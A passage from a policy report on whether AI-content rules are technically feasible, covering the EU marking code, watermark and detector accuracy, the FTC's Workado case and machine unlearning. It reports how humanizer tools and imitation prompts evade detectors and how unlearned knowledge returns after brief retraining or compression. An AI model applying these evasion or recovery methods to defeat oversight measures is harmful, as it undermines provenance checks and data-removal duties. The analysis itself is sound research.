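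He also discounted the impossibility theorem, citing later experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which watermarks resisted the attack presented with it. Those experiments are a good reason not to assume from the theorem that watermarks will fail in everyday use, but they don't refute it, because the theorem set no limit on how long an attacker might need.

For images and video, Fritz likewise found no complete solution. He judged signed metadata the most reliable method when it is present and watermarks moderately robust, and he recommended that providers use both. He criticized the C2PA standard for signed metadata because it doesn't require anyone to verify the claims a signer puts in a file's metadata. He also reported that it accepted signatures made with expired or revoked certificates. Watermarks had no common standard, so a platform would have to run a separate detector for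 each company's mark.

Serra and colleagues reached the same conclusion about audio. They found that companies could deploy signed metadata immediately, but that wide use of audio watermarks would depend on common standards and certification. They too recommended combining methods.

The agreement among the three studies is good evidence that one technique is not enough, but weaker evidence of how well any technique performs, partly because the studies use the law's terms differently. Fritz uses "reliability" to mean accurate detection with few errors, which Puccetti places under effectiveness. Puccetti's "reliability" includes resistance to forgery, which is separate from how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. An official who took "reliable" from one study and used it in the other's sense would be making a claim that neither author made.

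### How the Code turned these findings into instructions

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), and signing it is voluntary. The final version is dated 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty was to apply (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The influence of the studies is unusually easy to trace, because the Commission lists them among the materials the drafters considered and a recital in the Code cites "scientific reports" for its premise that a single technique rarely suffices.

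Signatories must mark images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs or Word documents with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The rule applies only "so long as no single marking technique can" meet all four legal requirements. A company may switch to another technique, even a single one, if it can prove to regulators that the result is at least as good.

Free-form text, such as words pasted into a message, cannot carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. Signatories must watermark any such text longer than 200 tokens, though the drafters accept that the mark may be less reliable than in a very long text. The scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues did well at that length, but the test used unedited output from a small model. The Code also expects marking solutions to withstand paraphrasing and repeated translation "to the extent technically feasible". How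 much this requires for text depends almost entirely on that qualification.

Companies must normally offer their detectors to the public free of charge. But they may restrict access to detectors for free-form text, because these could "produce misleading or low-confidence results". They must still give access, with safeguards, to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. The restriction lasts only until better detectors become the state of the art.

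This restriction is a sensible response to weak evidence, but it greatly reduces what the duty can achieve. Article 50(2) requires that text be detectable, and under the Code, detection by a verified expert can be enough. Someone wondering whether a product review came from a chatbot may have no way to check. Schools and universities can also get access, and a false result there could lead to an accusation against a student. These users are more likely than the public to receive training, but their mistakes can be more serious.

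The Code sets no numerical thresholds. A solution counts as effective if people can obtain and understand its results, and the Code states that there is "no quantitative evaluation metric" for this. For reliability, signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, but the Code gives no figure for "low". Puccetti noted that researchers usually report detection at a false positive rate of 1%, while a provider with heavy traffic might need fewer than one false positive in a million human-written texts. A 1% rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of those million texts, so two companies could both report low error rates when one's rate is 10,000 times the other's.

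Detection depends on the length and type of content, so a single threshold that suits a long essay would be unattainable for a short message, and a fixed figure could soon be out of date. The drafters could still have set different thresholds for different lengths and types of content, or required every company to report its detection rate at the same false positive rate. Without either, regulators will find it hard to compare companies' results.

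Until regulators have recognised benchmarks, companies must test their own systems before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use, with "internal benchmarks and industry best practices". They choose which attacks are plausible enough to test against, and bringing in independent experts is optional. National regulators can ask for the documentation and for access to the tools, so they can challenge the results. But the first evidence on whether a mark works will come from a company with a stake in the result. The dispute over Workado's advertised accuracy shows how much can depend on who chooses the test material.

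### When the duty began

Secondary accounts give different starting dates because the EU changed the timetable shortly before the duty took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have given existing systems six extra months, until 2 February 2027. The final law gives them four. The dates are therefore:

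- 2 August 2026 for generative AI systems that reached the market on or after that day.
- 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market before 2 August.

Signatories to the Code still face a deadline of 2 February 2027, but for a different task. By then they must make their watermark detectors work together in some form, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the content that indicates which detector to use.

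The extra four months apply only to the marking duty in Article 50(2), according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Other transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, were not delayed. Legislators justified the delay as time for companies to adapt "without disrupting the market", not as an admission that watermarks were too weak.

### Who signed, and what companies did before they had to

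By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section on marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, Stability AI, xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, so their absence doesn't mean they are breaking the law. According to the Commission, companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and national regulators will assess them case by case.

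The number 103 is also a poor measure of how much AI-made content carries a mark. Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona signed the same section as OpenAI, and firms that only sell marking tools could sign it too. The Code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal obligations.

The best baseline is from 2025, before the duty applied, when Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. Watermarks work best in images, and tools for attaching signed metadata were freely available, so technical impossibility is unlikely to explain most of the gap. More plausibly, many providers saw little reason to mark their output while nobody required it. As of early December 2026, the duty has covered older systems for only a few days, so it is too early to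 judge compliance. Repeating the study in 2027 would show how far the law changed providers' behavior.

Some generators will remain hard to reach, because people can run an open model without the developer's marking software. Puccetti suggested structural marking for these models, but rated it less effective than an ordinary watermark. Fritz expected little enforcement against individuals except in malicious cases. People who set out to deceive have the most reason to use an unmarked model, so little of the most harmful content could be marked even if compliance among large companies is high.

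### Does the mandate push the technology forward?

Supporters can defend the law as technology-forcing, and the low rate of voluntary marking is evidence for part of their case. A company needs a reason to use a watermark before it can be expected to refine one, and the first sentence of Article 50(2) provides that reason. Fritz added that if all the large providers mark their output, unmarked content may start to look suspicious, which would give smaller providers a reason to mark theirs too.

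The second sentence of Article 50(2) has the opposite effect. A technology-forcing rule sets a target beyond the present state of the art, whereas this sentence adjusts the target to "the generally acknowledged state of the art". A company that matches accepted practice can argue that it has done what is feasible, even if accepted practice is poor. The standard should rise once somebody demonstrates a better method, because other companies can then no longer call it infeasible. But regulators first need a trusted way to establish that the new method is better, and the common benchmarks do not exist yet. Until they do, a company that invests in a stronger watermark gains no clear legal advantage over one that does not.

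The Code's only firm requirement of this kind is the February 2027 deadline for making watermark detectors work together. Signatories must deliver a solution by then, even though the Code's drafters acknowledged that the relevant standards had yet to be developed. The measure on advancing the state of the art, which covers research, public benchmarks and exercises in breaking watermarks, is optional.

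How well the law fits the technology therefore depends on the medium. For images, video and sound, two layers of marking fit the evidence reasonably well, as long as nobody treats a missing mark as proof that content is real. For text, the EU created a duty that its own researchers had reason to doubt could be met, and the Code made it workable by accepting lower reliability and letting companies keep the detector from the public. California avoided that problem by excluding text from its law.

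## Can AI-made content be detected when it carries no mark?

Watermarks and signed metadata help only if whoever ran the model applied them and nobody has since removed them. Forensic detectors are meant to identify unmarked content by its statistical traits. The best commercial text detectors of 2026 rarely mislabel human writing as AI-made, and they catch nearly everything the main chatbots write in response to a simple prompt. They fail against some tools built to evade them, and they can't reliably distinguish a person's draft polished by AI from text written by AI. The evidence for image and sound detectors is weaker.

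### How forensic detectors work

The simplest text detectors rely on language models' tendency to favour probable words. The detector runs a text through a language model and averages how probable each word was, given the words before it. A high average suggests that AI wrote the text. Some tools also measure how much the predictability varies across the text, on the theory that human writing varies more than AI writing.

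Newer tools are trained classifiers. The developer gives a neural network many texts labelled human or AI, and the network learns patterns that separate them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how Pangram, a commercial detector, trains on human texts alongside closely matching AI texts, which forces the network to learn style instead of subject matter. Outsiders know little about how these products work. The same paper describes a rival, GPTZero, as a trained network, while the research organisation Epoch AI says GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are.

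Detectors for images, video and sound are mostly trained classifiers too, and look for traces that generators leave in texture or in a voice.

A classifier is trained to recognize only the kinds of output in its training data, so it can miss text from a new model even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested an open-source classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a model from 2019. On news articles by Claude Sonnet 4, its AUC was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Editing also makes AI text harder to detect, because it replaces some of the patterns the detector relies on. Detectors can also wrongly flag people who write in unfamiliar ways. For example, somebody with a small English vocabulary tends to choose common words, which a detector based on probability treats as a sign of AI.

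### Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every possible detector:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between AI text and human text. It is 0 if both sources are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text. At a distance of 0.2, even the best possible detector can't exceed an AUC of 0.68. The paper adds that an evader can shrink the distance by using an advanced model to imitate human writing.

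The theorem holds for any two sources, but it doesn't establish how much they differ. The prediction that detection will fail also assumes that AI text will keep getting closer to human text. That may not happen by itself, since developers train chatbots to be useful and a useful answer can still have a recognisable style. The bound applies only to one text at a time.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector can often use more than one sample. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones. A single sentence is weak evidence of who wrote it, but among 100 independent sentences, about 60 should contain the phrase if AI wrote them and about 40 if a person did. A detector that flags any count above 50 would wrongly flag fewer than 2% of human texts and miss fewer than 3% of AI texts. In general,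 the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples accumulate.

Combining samples to detect AI text assumes that they all have the same origin and that each adds new information. Sentences in one essay share a topic and an author, so they add less information than independent sentences would. Chakraborty's team also derived a bound for dependent samples, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). A platform can combine hundreds of posts from an account it suspects, but a teacher with one short essay has too little text to use this method.

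Both results treat "human writing" as a single source, but the people accused are individuals. If a student happens to use the telltale phrase in 60% of her sentences, the detector will wrongly flag a 100-sentence sample of her writing 97% of the time, and a longer sample makes this error more likely.

The two theorems are compatible, and test results give a rough idea of which matters more now. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram's lowest AUC in any category was 0.9979. By Sadasivan's formula, that requires a distance of at least 0.93 between human and AI text. Ordinary chatbot prose was therefore still far from human prose in 2025, at least in the genres tested.

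### What tests of text detectors have found

Early detectors were inaccurate, as their reputation suggests. OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, by the company's own figures. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that when Stanford researchers tried seven detectors the same year on essays by non-native English writers, the tools flagged more than half of the essays. OpenAI later cited possible harm to such writers as one reason for holding back another detection tool.

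Four more recent tests used human writing that predated ChatGPT or, in a few cases, coincided with its release, so a detector that flags it as AI-made is nearly always wrong. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages, from novels to restaurant reviews. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used application essays to an American master's programme. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts of scholarly articles. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established writers.

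| Test | Rule for flagging a text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Several thresholds | About 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Isley and colleagues | "AI" label (GPTZero: with high confidence) | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | Score of 0.50 or more | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | Detector's default verdict | 0% | 0% | 4% |

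The figures in the first row come from Chicago Booth Review, the business school's magazine. The open-source classifier in the same test wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the study. AI detectors therefore differ too much for any general claim about their accuracy. Results also vary by genre. Of Originality.ai's 19 errors in the Epoch AI test, 16 were on fiction, where it flagged 10% of human passages.

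If a tool makes no errors on *n* independent texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, that limit is about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because several passages came from each author. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* advertises a rate of 0.004%, or one in 25,000. To confirm that rate, an outsider would need to test about 75,000 human texts and find no errors.

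The risk of wrongly flagging a person also rises when an institution checks several of their texts. Each applicant in Isley's study submitted five essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the essays in any year before ChatGPT, but up to 1.4% of the applicants had at least one flagged. The definition of a violation matters even more. Pangram wrongly labeled 0.2% to 0.5% of applicants as "AI". Including its "mixed" label, for text partly written by AI, raised the figure to between 6.3% and 11.9%. A school that bans all use of AI would need to count the "mixed" label and accept the higher error rate.

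Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants more often than Americans. This is good evidence that the bias found in 2023 is not inevitable. It doesn't show that the detectors are fair to every learner of English, since applicants to a competitive master's programme write better than most. The tools can also be sensitive to stray material. In the same study, 865 essays were no longer labelled "AI" after the researchers removed headers, formatting marks and the printed essay questions.

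Detectors miss very little AI-written text when nobody has tried to disguise it. In June 2026, Epoch AI used simple prompts to get 297 passages from three leading models, and Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each missed at most two. The same models then wrote 297 passages imitating real authors, after seeing five samples of each author's work. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each detector missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. Changing the prompt was enough to produce the kind of evasion that Sadasivan's team had predicted.

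Even good detectors disagree about some published articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and ran them through GPTZero, which labelled 108 of them human. Nobody knows which tool was right, and the paper used an older version of Pangram than the 2026 tests did. Still, an editor who switched from Pangram to GPTZero could get a different verdict on about one in five flagged articles.

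### Polished drafts and disguised ones

Many institutions allow AI to correct a person's prose but not to write it, and detectors are poorly suited to enforcing that distinction. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve human-written abstracts without seeing the articles they summarised. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero had flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. The researchers then ran AI-written and AI-improved abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" sold for evading detectors, and more than 96% of them escaped both detectors.

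Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their evidence on evasion is stronger than their evidence on honest editing, because their prompt asked the model to rewrite the text and make it sound more human. That goes beyond correcting grammar, and some universities would forbid it. They also didn't check whether the humanizer preserved the meaning, so some of the disguised abstracts may have been useless. Their result still limits Jabarian and Imas's earlier finding that Pangram withstood humanizers. That study tested Pangram against a different product, StealthGPT, which is not evidence that Pangram can withstand other humanizers.

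### Images and sound

For images and video, Young and colleagues estimate that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on the output of known generators when nobody tries to fool them. They describe this figure as speculation based on Microsoft's analyses so far. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult material, meaning that more than 30% of the images they flagged as AI-made were not. Images in which AI has filled in only one area are harder to detect. AI-made audio is difficult to detect because detectors must handle many languages, accents, ages and recording qualities.

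An attacker who can query a detector repeatedly can learn how to deceive it, especially if it returns a confidence score. In Microsoft's experiments, one type of attack worked 41% of the time before the developers trained the detector on manipulated images, and 2% afterward. That improvement may not carry over to attacks the developers haven't seen. Young and colleagues also note that people trust a detector more as it becomes more reliable, so its remaining mistakes can do more harm.

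### The Workado case as an audit of a claim

The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado, the company that advertised a "98 percent" accurate text detector, is in effect an official audit of a feasibility claim. The FTC's *Complaint* shows that the familiar contrast between 98% and 53% compares two different measurements. It contains three figures:

- 98.3% was the advertised accuracy, which Workado took from tests on academic text.
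- 74.5% was the best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text.
- 53.2% was the share of AI-written non-academic text that the model caught.

The FTC's press release called the last figure an "accuracy rate" and said that the product did no better than a coin toss, but the figure is a detection rate, which leaves out how often the tool wrongly flags human writing. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model would have cleared about 96% of the human ones, compared with half for a coin toss. The complaint is worded more carefully and makes the comparison only for customers who want to know whether AI-written copy would be caught.

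The tests were also less independent than the press release implies. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, tested it and published the results online. Workado used their model without training or adjusting it, and never tested it on the marketing text that its customers submitted. The complaint cites no test by the FTC. Workado's claim was still unjustified, because it was almost 24 percentage points above the best relevant result, which was public.

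The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, settled the case without Workado admitting or denying the allegations. For 20 years, the company must support its claims with "competent and reliable evidence", which the order defines as tests or other evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must keep the test data and a record of how it kept training data out of the test. To address the original fault, it must also keep its reasons for thinking that the test material suits the product's expected uses.

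The order sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to run the tests. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing, and the FTC replied that the order was already adequate. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) said the company would have to post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website, but the final order doesn't require this. The FTC can demand the records, but customers and rival researchers cannot.

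### Where rules relied on detectors, and where they did not

Vanderbilt University disabled the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023. According to GradPilot, a commercial blog, the university calculated that a 1% false positive rate on 75,000 papers a year could mean about 750 wrongly flagged. Because the university gave the error rate as a reason, the evidence's influence on the decision gets the strongest grade. The calculation was reasonable on Turnitin's own figure, though it assumes that students wrote all the papers themselves. At the rates Isley and colleagues measured for GPTZero, another detector, the same number of papers would produce between 75 and 225 false flags, which would make the choice harder for a university deciding today.

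Rejecting detectors doesn't remove the risk of false suspicion. The master's programme in Isley's study banned AI-written essays but did not screen for them. When the researchers asked five admissions officers to judge whether 100 essays were AI-written, the officers' AUC was only 0.70. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results. Because the study doesn't say its findings were the reason, the timing supports only the middle grade of influence.

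In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. That would include a detector's verdict. A party could now cite measured error rates for the best tools on plain text, but would struggle to do so for paraphrased text or a compressed recording. The committee responsible also drafted a rule on deepfakes, but kept it in reserve instead of publishing it. Draft Rule 707 covers machine output in general and doesn't mention AI detectors, so its link to the evidence about them is of the weakest grade, a coincidence in time.

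The EU's code of practice on marking AI content makes forensic detection optional because its drafters judged the technique too immature to meet the law's requirements. The code itself gives this reason, so the judgment's influence on the rule again gets the strongest grade. The evidence supports the drafters on images, sound and disguised text. It is less clear on unedited text, since the best detectors now do about as well as the watermarks the code requires, and paraphrasing can defeat both.

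India took the opposite course and required large platforms to verify users' declarations, but there is no explicit claim about detectors whose influence could be graded. If a detector used for this wrongly flagged 5% of genuine images, a platform would face 50,000 false alarms for every million genuine images uploaded.

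## Can a trained model be made to forget what the law wants removed?

Privacy and copyright law cover the data that went into an AI model as well as what comes out of it, and can oblige a developer to remove that data. Methods that aim to do this after training are called machine unlearning. Developers can be sure that a piece of data has no effect on a model only if they train a new one without it, and even then the new model may produce the same content by other means. Methods that avoid full retraining mostly hide knowledge, which often returns after a little further training. It is also wrong to claim that a developer can do nothing about personal data in a model, although OpenAI had better grounds for parts of that claim than its critics acknowledged.

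### What the law can demand

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, for example if they have withdrawn consent or the organisation used the data unlawfully. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, but none for technical difficulty. It refers to "available technology" only when requiring an organisation that has made the data public to pass the request on to others. Article 16 separately lets people have inaccurate data corrected. Neither article mentions trained models.

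Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores none, and that people's rights therefore apply only to the inputs and outputs of the wider system. That December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter line. Its Opinion 28/2024 treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase the data concerned. Where that is impossible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if doing so is proportionate.

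The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the photo app Everalbum (2021), the diet company WW (2022) and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid (2023) to delete models or algorithms built on improperly obtained or used data. This is the bluntest of the remedies, and lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement. It is technically easy and leaves no doubt about the result. But those systems were specialised, and the same order against a general-purpose model would destroy a product trained on millions of people's data because of a small part of that data.

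American copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. When Anthropic settled with a group of authors in 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files, but it kept its models. Courts differ on whether a model is a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, London's High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion stored no copies of its training pictures. If the Munich view prevails, blocking the lyrics in a chatbot's answers won't be enough, because the infringing copy will still be in the model.

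### From retraining to filters

The most thorough method is to delete the data from the training set and train a new model from scratch, so that the data has no influence on it. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and a developer could hardly do it for every request.

Sharded training reduces the retraining needed to delete a person's data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, split the training data into separate shards, trained a small model on each, and combined the models' answers by vote. When somebody asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data. The developer can shorten this further by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and restarting from the last one made before the data came in.

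The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. With 20 equal shards, one request means repeating 5% of the training. If *k* people ask, and each person's data is in one randomly chosen shard, the expected share to repeat is

1 − (19/20)^*k*.

That is 64% for 20 requests and over 99% for 100. The assumption is generous, since a person whose name appears across the web may have data in every shard. In the team's own tests, sharding made deletion 4.63 times faster than full retraining on simple shopping records, but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image task. The developer must choose this design before training, so it can't be applied to models already trained without it.

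Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and alters the finished model. A common version continues the training with a modified goal, which is to minimise

*L*(keep) − *λL*(forget).

Here *L* is the model's prediction error on material it should retain and material it should lose, and *λ* sets how strongly training pushes the two errors apart. Training therefore makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text and is meant to preserve everything else. Other versions scramble the model's internal signals when a prompt concerns the unwanted topic. Researchers have proved that some approximate methods, mainly those for simpler models, produce a model statistically close to a retrained one, but most methods for language models have no such proof.

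An output filter is separate software that checks each answer and blocks it if it contains, say, a protected lyric or a private address, without changing the model. Developers can add a filter within hours and change it at any time.

In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, brought academic experts and data protection regulators together to discuss these methods. According to *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), the experts agreed that developers did not yet routinely use retraining or approximate unlearning to remove information, and mostly relied on filters. One option was to collect deletion requests and handle them together at the next scheduled retraining. But one expert warned that developers might train new base models less often and update old ones instead. A policy that relies on the next retraining therefore needs to specify when it will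 happen.

### Why removing data and blocking outputs are different

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make the most thorough case against treating unlearning as a general legal remedy. The 37 authors include computer scientists and lawyers. They distinguish *removal*, which eliminates the influence of training data on a model, from *suppression*, which makes unwanted output less likely. Their argument runs as follows:

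1. A model is not a database. Training spreads the influence of each document across billions of numbers, so nobody can find one person's record in them and delete it. Removal in the strict sense means taking the document out of the training set and training again.
2. Only something that is in the training set can be taken out of it. A model also learns patterns that no single document contains, and it combines them into new output.
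3. A model can therefore produce content resembling something that its developer removed. Removal does not guarantee suppression.
4. A filter or a change in the model's behaviour can block the content while the training data continues to influence the model. Suppression does not amount to removal, which matters if the legal complaint is that the developer had no right to train on the data.
5. Users bring information of their own. If somebody pastes the removed facts into a prompt, the model can reason about them as if it had never lost them.

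Suppose a court orders a developer to stop an image generator from copying Disney's drawings of Mickey Mouse, and the developer deletes every such drawing and retrains. The new model may still be able to draw him. Cooper and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, a model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model still drew a recognisable Mickey.

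The developer could also delete the holiday photographs, then pictures of fancy-dress costumes and other cartoon mice. Each deletion makes Mickey Mouse less likely to appear, but it also removes material nobody objected to and may prevent lawful parodies. Or the developer could keep the model and add a filter. Somebody must train the filter on pictures of Mickey Mouse so that it can recognise him, and the system as a whole still contains the information the court wanted removed. A filter for personal data has the same problem, since the operator may have to keep a list of the facts it promised to remove.

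The logic is sound, but it shows only that neither approach is guaranteed to work. One picture of Mickey Mouse shows that a clean training set can fail to prevent a likeness, but not how often it does. The law seldom requires a guarantee. In a 2019 case about Google, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a search engine could honour a removal request by hiding links from users in the EU, if its measures at least "seriously discourage" them from finding the page by searching for the person's name. Cooper and colleagues themselves recommend that judges and regulators ask for reasonable best efforts.

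They also predict that unlearning is unlikely to improve significantly "anytime soon", which is itself a feasibility claim, though a negative one. Many of them worked for Google or Microsoft when they wrote the paper, and such companies would benefit from a best-efforts standard. Accepting the forecast, unlike the numbered argument, partly depends on trusting them. The roundtable doesn't corroborate it independently, because Cooper was one of the four academic researchers who took part.

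### How easily forgotten knowledge returns

Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model questions to see whether it can still answer. *TOFU*, a benchmark from 2024, contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers first train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget some of them. *WMDP*, another benchmark from that year, has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Several methods reduce a model's *WMDP* score almost to the level of guessing while leaving most of its general knowledge intact.

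A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer expresses it. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed. They then asked about the other facts, which nobody could infer from the first group. If the information were gone, the retraining should not have helped, but the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. A model that answered 70% of the questions correctly before unlearning would return to about 62%.

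Very little further training may be enough to restore what a model was made to forget. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, undid leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which even training on unrelated, harmless text restored a model's ability to answer questions about biological hazards.

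Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) compressed models that had been through unlearning designed to preserve their other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before compression, and 83% after compression to four bits per number. A company could therefore pass an unlearning test in good faith, then undo much of the unlearning by compressing the model for release.

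Standard benchmarks miss most of this because they test the model as the unlearning method left it. Deeb and Roger add that facts taught shortly before the test, like *TOFU*'s invented authors, may be easier to remove than facts learned in the original training, which are the ones that matter legally. Multiple-choice questions also can't show what a model would do with a document a user supplies.

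How much this matters depends on who can alter the model. Suppression may hold up reasonably well against ordinary users when a chatbot runs only on its developer's servers, because they can't retrain it. But anybody can download and retrain an open model, and its developer can't impose a filter on the copies. Under the EDPB's opinion, authorities have to consider the means people are reasonably likely to use to extract data. A moderately skilled user can easily run sixteen training steps.

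Unlearning can also expose the people it should protect. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a law review article, cites experiments in which an attacker compared a model before and after unlearning and inferred from the differences whose data the developer had deleted. Asking to be forgotten could therefore draw attention to a person, at least if both versions are available.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

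Data filtering avoids the problem by excluding material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on knowledge that could help make a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with documents on the subject removed by automatic filters. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

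The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By the team's measure, this was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods that alter a model after training. The result is only roughly comparable with the 16 steps in Che's study, since the models and tests differ. Still, the gap supports the explanation that further training can quickly restore knowledge a model still has, but must teach absent knowledge from scratch.

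The study also confirmed the fifth step of Cooper's argument. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt. A model with a search tool could therefore find and use much of what its developer had left out.

Filters miss some documents, and a few may be enough to teach a large model what the filter was meant to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the effect of such mistakes. During training, they directed what the model learned from documents labelled as covering the unwanted subject into a chosen group of parameters, then deleted that group. What the model learned from unlabelled documents on the same subject tended to end up there too. Recovering the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after a standard unlearning method. The models were small, and the experiments removed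 broad subjects such as biology.

Neither study shows that a developer can erase one person. Biological weapons have their own vocabulary, so a classifier can find most of the relevant documents. Documents that mention a private individual are harder to find, because the person may share a name with hundreds of others and the documents may be about something else. Filtering also happens before training, so it can support a rule about what developers must exclude from their next model, but it can't help them comply with an Article 17 request about the current one.

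### Could OpenAI have corrected a date of birth?

In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was not possible. It said it could block information on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

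This account comes from a party to the dispute, but it is detailed enough to test. OpenAI said in its reply that nobody can correct a fact in the model, and that no filter can block one fact about a person without also blocking the others.

The claim about the model was largely right. The wrong date may never have been in the training data. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), explain that models generate such errors from patterns rather than copying them from faulty records. In that case there is nothing to delete, and retraining would not reliably help. Adding the correct date to the training data many times would make the right answer more likely but would not guarantee it.

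"Impossible" was still too strong. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) had already described a way to change single facts inside a language model. Researchers later found that such edits can disturb related facts, and that many edits in a row damage the model. In 2024 it would have been accurate to say that researchers could correct a fact in the laboratory, but nobody had shown how to do so reliably for millions of people.

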